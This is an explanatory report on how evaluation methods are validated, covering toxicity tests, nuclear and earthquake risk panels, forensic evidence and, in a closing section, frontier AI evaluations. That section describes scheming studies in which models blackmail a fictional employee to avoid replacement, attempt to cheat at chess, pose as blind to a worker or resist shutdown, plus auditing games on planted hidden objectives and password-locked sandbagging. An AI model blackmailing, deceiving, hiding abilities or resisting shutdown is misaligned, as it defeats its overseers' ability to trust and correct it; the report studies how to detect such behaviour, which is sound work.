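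| Method | Human sensitisers detected | Human non-sensitisers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-binding test | 82% | 82% |
| Skin cell test | 71% | 82% |
| Immune cell test | 87% | 55% |
| Two out of three | 83% | 82% |
| Mouse test | 94% | 22% |

A majority vote of the three tests caught 83% of sensitisers, compared with the roughly 90% it would have caught if the tests had missed sensitisers independently. The gap is about four chemicals, so some of it could be chance. But the tests also share a weakness. Some substances become sensitisers only after they react with air or with enzymes in the skin, and most laboratory tests reproduce these reactions poorly. Of 29 such chemicals that were positive in mice, the protein-binding test missed seven and the skin cell test nine. Knight and Leveson's programs had failed together for a similar reason.

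The vote is more accurate when laboratories treat results near a cut-off as inconclusive, as the guideline now requires. It then correctly identifies 89% of sensitisers and 88% of non-sensitisers, but gives no result for some chemicals. In the comparison with mouse data, it reached a conclusion for 134 of 168 chemicals.

OECD's *Guideline No. 497* describes its combined approaches as at least as informative as the mouse test for telling sensitisers from other chemicals. That is true if missed sensitisers and false alarms count equally, since averaging the percentages of sensitisers and non-sensitisers correctly identified gives 83% for the vote and 58% for the mouse test. A regulator who cared only about catching sensitisers would still prefer the mouse test.

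The mouse test's 22% also rests on very few chemicals. The published percentages imply that it correctly identified two of nine non-sensitisers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 60%.

### When the reference is wrong

Every new toxicity test has to be compared with something, and good human data are scarce. The OECD guidance therefore makes animal data the default reference. But regulators accepted many of the older animal tests because they had long been in use, without the formal validation regulators now ask of replacements.

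The mouse results show what an imperfect reference can do. The percentages above correspond to these numbers:

| | Sensitiser in people | Not a sensitiser in people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in mice | 44 | 7 |
| Negative in mice | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that the human classifications are right and that a new test always matches them. If validators compare this perfect test with the mouse results, it will detect only 44 of the 51 substances classed as sensitisers in mice (86%) and clear only two of the five classed as non-sensitisers (40%). Its overall accuracy will be 46 out of 56 (82%).

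For comparison, *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model* describes a trial of an artificial-skin test with 20 chemicals and four laboratories. To pass, the test had to detect at least 85% of sensitisers, correctly identify at least 65% of non-sensitisers and reach an overall accuracy of 85%. The perfect test would fail two of these three requirements on the 56 chemicals above. Trial organisers can reduce this problem by choosing chemicals whose status is clear, which is a good reason for the OECD's advice despite its drawback.

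Comparing new tests with flawed results also gives higher scores to tests that make the same mistakes. A test that matched the mouse test exactly, errors included, would score 100%. Derek Nexus, a commercial computer program that predicts sensitisers from chemical structure, may partly benefit from this, because the training data for such programs included results from mice and guinea pigs. It classified as negative 73% of the chemicals that were negative in mice, but only 45% of those that were negative in people. Only 11 chemicals were negative in people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

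Earlier analyses had found that the mouse test gave poorly reproducible estimates of how *strong* a sensitiser is. The OECD group removed studies that did not meet its quality criteria and found that the resulting classifications were highly reproducible. Most exceptions were borderline chemicals, which fell between sensitiser and non-sensitiser. These made up 31 of the 194 chemicals with mouse data and 38 of the 104 with human data. The group called its findings on reproducibility preliminary because few chemicals had been through the mouse test more than once.

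If those findings hold, most of the mouse test's false alarms come from bias rather than random variation, so repeating the test would usually give the same wrong answer. Validators can average out random variation by repeating the test, but they need a different kind of evidence to detect bias.

A dispute about oily chemicals shows how hard it can be to tell which test is wrong. When researchers compared the immune cell test with mouse data, it missed oily chemicals more often than other chemicals, so its OECD guideline told users to disregard negative results for oily ones. Danish experts suggested that oily chemicals dissolve poorly in the watery test liquid and never reach the cells. But many of the chemicals that the cell tests supposedly missed were toxic to the cells, so these chemicals must have reached them.

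In *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023) argued that the reference might be wrong instead. They checked mouse results against human data and found that positives were significantly more likely to be false for oily chemicals than for others. Natsch works for Givaudan, which had an interest in the new methods, but his co-authors came from American and European government bodies. The human evidence remains thin, and the OECD group, which had human classifications for only 12 oily chemicals, drew no firm conclusion about how many sensitisers the new methods miss.

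### Is validation too slow?

Developers have long complained about how much time validation takes. At a meeting of ICCVAM's advisers, Kristie Sullivan of the Institute for In Vitro Sciences said that validation was too slow and the bar too high, and that many usable methods went unused because nobody had validated them (SACATM, *Summary Minutes Scientific Advisory Committee on Alternative Toxicological Methods Meeting*, 2025). Her institute runs tests of this kind, so it would probably gain from easier acceptance, but others at the meeting also wanted a faster process.

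Ellen Berg, one of the advisers, thought instead that developers put methods into validation too early. The meeting had heard about a test that used a line of human cells called MCF-7 to detect chemicals that act like oestrogen. Its validation took years and failed, probably because of minor differences in how the laboratories worked. The funding ran out before anyone could confirm the cause, so it is still unclear whether the method was unsound or the instructions were incomplete.

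Berg thinks more preparation would save time. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* describes a recent American trial whose organisers followed this approach. Three of the four laboratories sent staff to train with the test's developers, and all four practised on control samples before the validation began. The OECD is also revising Guidance Document 34 to include clearer criteria for when a method is ready. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* gives 2027 as the expected completion date.

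ICCVAM addressed Sullivan's complaint more directly in a 2024 report on validation. Ten of its 17 member agencies took part, according to the National Toxicology Program, which supports the committee. *Validation Powerlifting* (Daniel, Casey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the report advises against basing confidence in a method entirely on a round-robin trial or on comparison with animal data. Reviewers should also consider whether the method reflects the biology of the species of interest, how well its developers understand its technical limits, and whether the data are sound and open to independent review. How much evidence they need depends on the *context of use*, meaning the decision the results will support and the conditions in which people will use them.

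Whether a test is accurate enough can depend on how it will be used. Suppose a cosmetics company has 1,000 possible ingredients, of which 200 are sensitisers. Its test detects 89% of sensitisers and clears 88% of other chemicals, as the two-out-of-three approach did when its results were conclusive. The test flags 178 sensitisers and 96 non-sensitisers. It clears the remaining 726 ingredients, including 22 sensitisers. If the company is only choosing ingredients for further study, later tests can catch those 22. If this is the last check before sale, about 3% of the ingredients it approves will be sensitisers. A regulator could reasonably accept the test for the first use and reject it for the second.

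The flexible approach makes it harder for developers to predict what a regulator will want. Patricia Silveyra, another ICCVAM adviser, said that researchers worried about this uncertainty and feared that including unvalidated methods in grant applications would reduce their chances of funding. ICCVAM now holds forums where developers present their methods and regulators tell them what is missing.

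### The FDA's approach

The FDA formally accepts tools for a specific context of use through a procedure called *qualification*. A developer of a new kind of tool for drug testing submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the full evidence. The agency aims to review these within three, six and ten months respectively, a total of 19 months excluding the developer's own studies. An FDA official told the SACATM meeting that developers did not have to compare their tools with animal tests, and that the agency would rather see how a tool responds to compounds with known effects. Qualification therefore avoids some of the problems of using animal tests as the reference. It also requires the agreement of only one regulator, whereas an OECD guideline requires many countries to agree but gives developers access to all of them. In practice, qualification has also been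 slow. Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior FDA official, acknowledged that the programme was inefficient and stressed that developers could submit data from tools that had not gone through it.

The FDA had published a roadmap for reducing animal testing of drugs in April 2025, five months before that meeting. In draft guidance from March 2026, it asks developers to define the context of use, show that the method is relevant to human biology and technically sound, and explain how it will help with a regulatory decision. Xtalks' *FDA Sets Framework for Non-Animal Methods in Preclinical Testing* reports that developers do not have to validate a method fully before using it, but must show that its data are reliable and relevant to the question at hand.

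In September, the FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule still allows animal studies and does not change the standard of evidence. The agency also opened a database of 25 examples of non-animal methods in its public drug reviews. The examples can show developers what FDA reviewers have accepted, but acceptance does not show how accurately a method predicts harm in people. Measuring that accuracy would require comparing the method's predictions with what happened to patients.

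Accepting methods case by case may be faster, but it loses some of the benefit of a shared guideline. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that specialists who reviewed the roadmap's first year saw early effects, but expected it to be hard to expand and to align with other countries' rules. Until those rules match, a company that persuades the FDA to accept data from human cells may still have to test the same drug on animals to sell it elsewhere.

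## Expert panels and outside reviews of disputed methods

Toxicologists can try a new test on chemicals whose effects they already know, but nobody can check a forecast of reactor meltdowns or major earthquakes that way because the events are too rare. When experts dispute such a forecast, governments often convene a panel. Some panels pool opinions about a quantity that nobody can measure. Others examine the evidence for a method that a profession already trusts, and may conclude that the profession is wrong.

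### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the risk from nuclear power plants, partly to advise Congress on a law limiting the industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety officials, supported the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

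Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches as each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and traces the component faults that could cause it. Engineers estimate the probability of each fault and combine the figures into a probability for the whole accident, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. As with separately written programs, the result can be far too low if engineers treat faults with a shared cause as independent.

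In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Its press release put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing someone who lived near a plant at one in five billion. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977, after complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

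In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, but they criticized how Rasmussen's study had applied them. They found that the study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and handled shared causes of failure poorly. They were certain that it understated the uncertainty in its results, but they could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis repeated this last point on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

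The reviewers could find a wrong formula or a missing source of uncertainty by reading the calculations, but checking the final figure required far more operating experience than existed. The study had estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out only rates above about one per 100 reactor-years. One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

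The utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that the two reviews agreed on most issues, but argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of four. Walter Loewenstein, who worked at EPRI, had nevertheless signed the Lewis report, which did not conclude whether the figures were too pessimistic or too optimistic.

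The NRC had chosen reviewers who were experts and who held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. An industry employee and the sceptic von Hippel agreed that the error bands were too narrow, so neither side could easily dismiss the finding as biased. However, the group was not wholly detached from the NRC, since Robert Budnitz, one of its members, became deputy director of the commission's research office a month before the report came out.

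The NRC accepted the findings. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. In the same statement, the NRC supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. It told its staff that they could use the method to compare designs or accident sequences, but should not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision. A comparison can still be correct despite some errors that make an absolute estimate wrong. If bad data double the estimated risk of two designs, for example, the safer one still ranks first.

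Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's main lessons, that small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk. Two months after Hendrie's letter, all three played a part in the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident greatly increased interest in probabilistic risk assessment. In 1988 the NRC asked plant operators to look for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents or make them worse, which they mostly did with this method. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method in all regulatory matters as far as the data allowed. The method had persuaded regulators because it was useful for finding weak points, although nobody had shown that its absolute risk figures were accurate.

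### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. The question became more pressing when the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for the utilities, then each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Both used *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, which estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how large and frequent they are, and how the shaking weakens with distance. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that experts had to rely on their judgement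 for much of this.

The studies both covered 56 sites and ranked them in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. An owner deciding whether to strengthen a plant could therefore get very different advice from two groups of competent scientists with similar data.

Livermore and EPRI had consulted their experts differently. According to an NRC history, Livermore sent questionnaires to individual experts, kept their answers anonymous and did not bring the experts together. EPRI put experts on earthquake sources into three-person teams of a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and gave every team the same database. The teams met at workshops to discuss rival hypotheses.

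One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion also gave estimates far outside the range of the other four, which strongly affected the average. To see how, suppose that four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 ≈ 0.0002

That is about 1 in 5,000, or roughly 20 times the figure that four of the five experts gave.

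Livermore's researchers later traced the disagreement to how the teams had obtained the experts' judgements. Allowing for this reduced the differences to small factors, according to a panel of the National Research Council, which does studies for the US National Academies and is separate from the NRC. Livermore's estimates still tended to be higher for the rare, strong shaking that matters most to reactors.

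### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy asked seven specialists to work out how such studies should use experts. They called themselves the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), and their chairman was Budnitz, from the Lewis group. Their main report, *Recommendations for PSHA*, appeared in 1997. In a shorter account, *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) distinguish four things that "consensus" might mean:

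1. Every expert believes in the same model or value.
2. Every expert believes in the same probability distribution for an uncertain value.
3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents their group.
4. They agree that a combined distribution represents the whole scientific community.

SSHAC aimed for the fourth. Scientists who disagree about earthquakes may still agree on a fair description of their disagreement. Standards committees, by contrast, have to vote on a single text.

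Budnitz and colleagues rejected automatic averaging of the experts' answers. They argued that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or equally dependent on one another. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent. A small panel may also be unrepresentative of its field. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight, even if only one specialist in a hundred held it.

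With a weight of one in 100, the fifth expert in the earlier calculation would raise the estimate to about 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5,000. But this expert might be right, so SSHAC did not treat an unusual opinion alone as grounds for a lower weight. The expert also had to have failed to support it with data or reasoning that the others found solid. This rule protects a dissenter with good evidence if the other experts recognise that the evidence is good.

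The procedure is meant to make equal weights reasonable by giving all the experts the same data and having them question one another's reasoning. It also separates roles that earlier studies had confused. *Resource experts* present data impartially. *Proponent experts* argue for a particular model and defend it against challenges. *Evaluator experts* weigh the competing models, including any of their own, and build the distribution used in the hazard calculation. An independent peer review panel follows the work and checks whether the evaluators have justified their choices.

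There are four levels of study. At Level 1, a small team relies mainly on published work, and at Level 2 it also contacts outside experts. Level 3 adds at least three formal workshops and continuous peer review. Level 4 has the same main elements, but separate experts or teams each make their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally trustworthy. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it told the operators of American reactors to reassess their earthquake hazards, and they used Level 3 studies.

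The National Research Council panel that reviewed the procedure praised the workshops and the separation of roles, but was not sure that experts could assess the views of a whole scientific community. The goal later changed, and under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), evaluators should capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Evaluators should leave out a model they consider indefensible, even if other scientists support it, and explain why. They no longer have to guess what absent colleagues think, but the result depends more on their own judgement.

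The guidelines are also meant to counter known biases. For example, people tend to stay too close to the first number they see, so organisers may hide the absolute strength of the shaking in early results. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows what a plant can withstand could drift towards a convenient answer.

The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from following the procedure and from the peer review panel's endorsement. Earthquake records will not provide a test soon either. Shaking expected once in 10,000 years at any given site would occur only 0.3 times on average across 60 sites in 50 years.

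If two SSHAC studies of the same site agreed, this would be evidence of reliability, which the Livermore and EPRI studies had lacked. It would be weaker evidence of validity, since both panels might share a mistaken theory of how earthquakes happen. The people who judge the procedure also tend to use it. Kevin Coppersmith, a consultant who served on the original committee, helped write the 2018 guidelines, and he and his coauthors interviewed many others who had worked on SSHAC studies. Such people know the procedure's practical problems well, but they also have a stake in its success.

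### Fingerprint examiners and a wrong match

Forensic examiners compare marks from crime scenes with samples from suspects. Unlike seismologists, they can test their methods easily, because researchers can collect marks from known fingers, guns or shoes. Yet courts accepted fingerprint comparisons for about a century before anyone measured examiners' accuracy in a large study.

A mistake in 2004 showed that fingerprint examiners can agree and still be wrong. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid, the FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed on the match, and so did an outside examiner a court had appointed for the defence. Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's. The later FBI examiners had known their colleague's conclusion, so their agreement was not independent.

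In 2009 a National Research Council committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review that Congress had requested. The committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. It included people who had run crime laboratories as well as statisticians and lawyers, so critics could not dismiss its members as ignorant of the work. The committee recommended an independent federal institute for forensic science, which Congress never created.

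In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the first large test of fingerprint examiners. The FBI had commissioned it after the Mayfield case, and two of the four authors worked there. The 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers made the different-finger pairs difficult by searching a database of prints from 58 million people for close lookalikes. Examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print was good enough to use, then called the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

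Five examiners made six false matches between them, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The false negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners missed at least one true match. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught these errors. When the researchers retested some of the examiners on the same prints, the examiners repeated none of the four false matches included in the retest, but they repeated 30% of their false negatives.

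The examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study, much like the pipe inspectors in the nuclear trials. Crime laboratories also have checks that the study left out. The study's error rates therefore do not show how often a particular laboratory makes mistakes in real cases, though they are good evidence that trained examiners can tell most prints apart.

### What PCAST demanded

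In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more could be done to ensure that forensic evidence was valid. PCAST's staff and members compiled more than 2,000 papers, and its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), evaluated methods of comparing marks and samples.

PCAST distinguished two requirements. *Foundational validity* means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a known error rate. *Validity as applied* means that a particular examiner can use the method properly and did so in the case before the court. For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement, PCAST insisted on *black-box studies*, in which many examiners judge samples of known origin and researchers count the errors without needing to know how the examiners reached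 their answers. PCAST held that neither long experience nor good professional practice could replace such studies.

| Method | PCAST's conclusion on foundational validity |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Established |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not established when analysts rely on judgement; some software is reliable within limits |
| Fingerprints | Established, but with a substantial false positive rate |
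| Firearm marks | Not established, with only one suitable study |
| Marks of wear on shoes | Not established, with no suitable studies |
| Bite marks | Not established, with poor prospects |
| Hair | The Department of Justice's supporting evidence was inadequate |

For fingerprints, PCAST relied mainly on Ulery's study and one in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and counted only comparisons in which examiners reached a firm conclusion. On that basis, Ulery's study had six false matches in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In the Miami-Dade study, 42 of 995 firm conclusions about prints from different fingers were wrong, or about 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Many of these errors may have been clerical. Still, either rate would probably have surprised jurors who had heard examiners claim near-perfect accuracy.

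PCAST gave little weight to several earlier firearms studies that reported very low error rates, because their design made matching easier than it is in real cases. Examiners received a set of bullets and a set of guns, and every bullet came from one of the guns. Once they had matched the easy bullets, they could match the rest more easily by elimination. In real cases, the right gun may be missing, so examiners can't rely on elimination.

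Bite-mark comparison failed at an earlier stage. Dentists who practised it assumed that people's teeth are distinctive and that skin records the differences accurately. In one study, about 39 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to say if each was a human bite. They agreed unanimously on only four. The few tests of accuracy found high false positive rates. PCAST advised the government not to spend much on trying to fix the method.

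PCAST's review differed from a SSHAC study, in which evaluators weigh informed opinions because there isn't enough evidence to settle the question. PCAST could set aside examiners' confidence in bite-mark analysis because the method could be tested directly, and the results were poor. If PCAST had averaged the profession's opinions, it might have approved the method even though examiners could not agree on what they were looking at.

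### Replies from prosecutors and examiners

The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science needed high standards but rejected many of PCAST's conclusions. It argued that PCAST had invented its own criteria and had ignored published studies that seemed to meet them. PCAST asked for those studies and reported in an addendum (PCAST, 2017) that the Department of Justice had none to add. This weakened the claim that PCAST had ignored studies, but it did not settle whether the criteria were right.

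The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to Obama that it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Department of Justice would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. In a longer reply published in 2021, the department denied that black-box studies were the only way to establish validity and argued that scientists could combine several kinds of evidence.

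The department's general point is reasonable, since toxicologists and European nuclear inspectors combine trials with knowledge of how a method works. But evidence other than trials has to bear on accuracy. Someone who knows how gun barrels scratch bullets can understand why a match might be possible, but still won't know from that how often examiners declare a false one.

PCAST's six-member working group included a geneticist, a physicist and a geologist, but no practising forensic examiner. Its members had no professional stake in the methods, but opponents could say that they did not understand the work. PCAST had consulted forensic scientists and nine current or former federal judges. Harry Edwards, the judge who co-chaired the 2009 committee, also co-chaired PCAST's panel of advisers, so the two reviews were not completely independent.

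A working group appointed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science soon reached a similar view of fingerprints. AAAS (2017) concluded that examiners could not justify claims to have traced a print to a single person, because nobody knows how many other people might have similar prints. One of the group's four members was a fingerprint examiner, which made it harder to blame the conclusion on outsiders' ignorance.

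### What courts and standards bodies did next

The 2009 review led to a National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Department of Justice allowed to expire in 2017. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a second body that still reviews and promotes forensic standards. In 2018 the Department of Justice told its fingerprint examiners not to claim absolute certainty or a zero error rate, but it still let them report that a print came from a particular person.

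NIST also began reviewing the scientific basis of individual methods, as PCAST had recommended. In 2023 it reported that research did not support the main assumptions of bite-mark analysis. Texas's forensic science commission had already recommended in 2016 that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until further research supported them. Steven Chaney's case had prompted the commission's inquiry. A jury convicted him of murder in 1987 after a dentist testified that there was only a "one to a million" chance that someone else had left the mark. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018.

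Most judges continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence, although some limited what examiners could say. The legal tests partly explain this. Courts in some states ask whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. A judge who counts only practising examiners as that community may get a different answer from one who also counts statisticians. Federal courts and those in many states also consider testing and error rates, but they have long-standing precedents for admitting the older methods. The federal rules were amended in 2023 to emphasise that whoever offers expert testimony must show that it is more likely than not to be reliable.

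In the same year, Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 in *Abruquah v. State* that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. By then researchers had run more black-box studies, and the judges had to consider how to score the many comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive. The error rates were low if those answers did not count as errors and much higher if they did.

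## What is known about how well frontier AI evaluations work

Before releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer normally runs evaluations to find out whether it could be dangerous. These are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model works through a staged task, or auditors spend days searching it for hidden flaws. Researchers have begun to test these methods on cases where they know the right answer, as the organisers of the pipe trials did with implanted cracks. They have measured a few detection rates and even fewer false alarm rates.

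### How researchers build benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, contains school maths problems, and people have treated a high score on it as a sign that a model can reason. If the score supports that claim, the benchmark has *construct validity*, a term psychologists use for tests of qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality.

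*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. An AI model screened out most of those, and 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand. The experts then answered the same questions about each paper, such as how it defined what it was measuring and where its tasks came from.

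Most of the papers (78%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For instance, some benchmarks test whether a model is "harmless", which people define in many ways. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The choice of tasks was often haphazard. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from datasets that happened to be available, and only 17% included any tasks sampled at random from a defined range. This can bias the results. If a benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, most of its numbers will be easy to work with, so a high score won't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

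Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose that one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 85 right on a different random set of 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.054

That is more than five percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same questions would make the comparison more precise, but evaluators would still need to do the calculation.

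Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and score its components separately.
2. Stop other abilities, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of interest.
4. Explain the limitations of any older dataset that the benchmark reuses.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions back.
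6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Analyse the mistakes that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

GSM8K shows why the fifth recommendation matters. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems than on GSM8K itself, probably because they had learned from the published GSM8K problems.

The review relies on expert judgement. When reviewers assessed 46 papers twice, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which on a yes-or-no question would mean giving the same answer 76% of the time. The recommendations came from reading the reviewers' notes and discussing them over five meetings. They are sensible, but nobody has tested whether benchmarks that follow them predict real behaviour better than others do. Fenton and Neil had found the same gap in software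 standards. The review covers only conference papers, so it may have missed benchmarks that AI companies developed and released themselves.

### The dispute over scheming studies

Some evaluations look for *scheming*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing unintended goals. In a typical study, researchers give a model a goal, put an obstacle in its way and see whether it lies or breaks rules to get past it.

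In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were excited by anecdotes such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

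Summerfield and colleagues argued that the scheming literature relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described its results in exaggerated terms.

In a widely repeated anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when researchers told them to, which shows that models can hide what they know when instructed to, but not that they would do so otherwise.

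A better control condition could separate these explanations. Some studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down, and treat any resistance to shutdown as alarming. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model wavered there too, its wavering over shutdown would be weaker evidence of a wish to survive.

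They accepted that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But they objected to the study's broader definition of cheating, which also counted unexpected moves that might simply have been bad.

The sharpest replies came from researchers on a study in which Anthropic's models, facing replacement, blackmailed a fictional employee. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that he had set out to create a shocking demonstration. When a model found a harmless way out, the researchers changed the scenario to close it off. But Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His co-author Evan Hubinger said the team had made very clear that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

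Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, complained that critics were grouping his work with weaker studies. But Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in his 2024 study, which compared how a model behaved when it had and had not been told that refusing requests would lead to retraining. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, agreed that machine learning researchers needed more training in experimental design. He also thought that fast, less rigorous exploration would remain necessary because models change quickly.

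The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. A contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, and Lynch claimed little more than that. It can't show how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, which a regulator would want to know. No one knows how often scheming evaluations miss models that scheme or wrongly flag ones that don't, because there is no agreed way to tell which models scheme.

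### Planting a flaw and looking for it

An *auditing game* avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. In a game Anthropic published in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

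Every team in that game examined a model that had something to hide, so the game could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) corrected this by including harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. The organisers trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a password, so they could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless, although two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine all five models, and then 80 more in which they could also train them.

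People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor instead. They trained 56 models, using four combinations of training methods to plant each of 14 traits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. The auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

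Two later studies looked at false alarms. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people examined records of research projects, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read answers from an ordinary model that nobody had given a hidden trait.

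| What auditors looked for | Auditors | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective in one model | Four teams | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Sandbagging in five models | One team | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| The same, with training allowed | Same team | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
| Planted traits in 56 models, by chat alone | AI auditor | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
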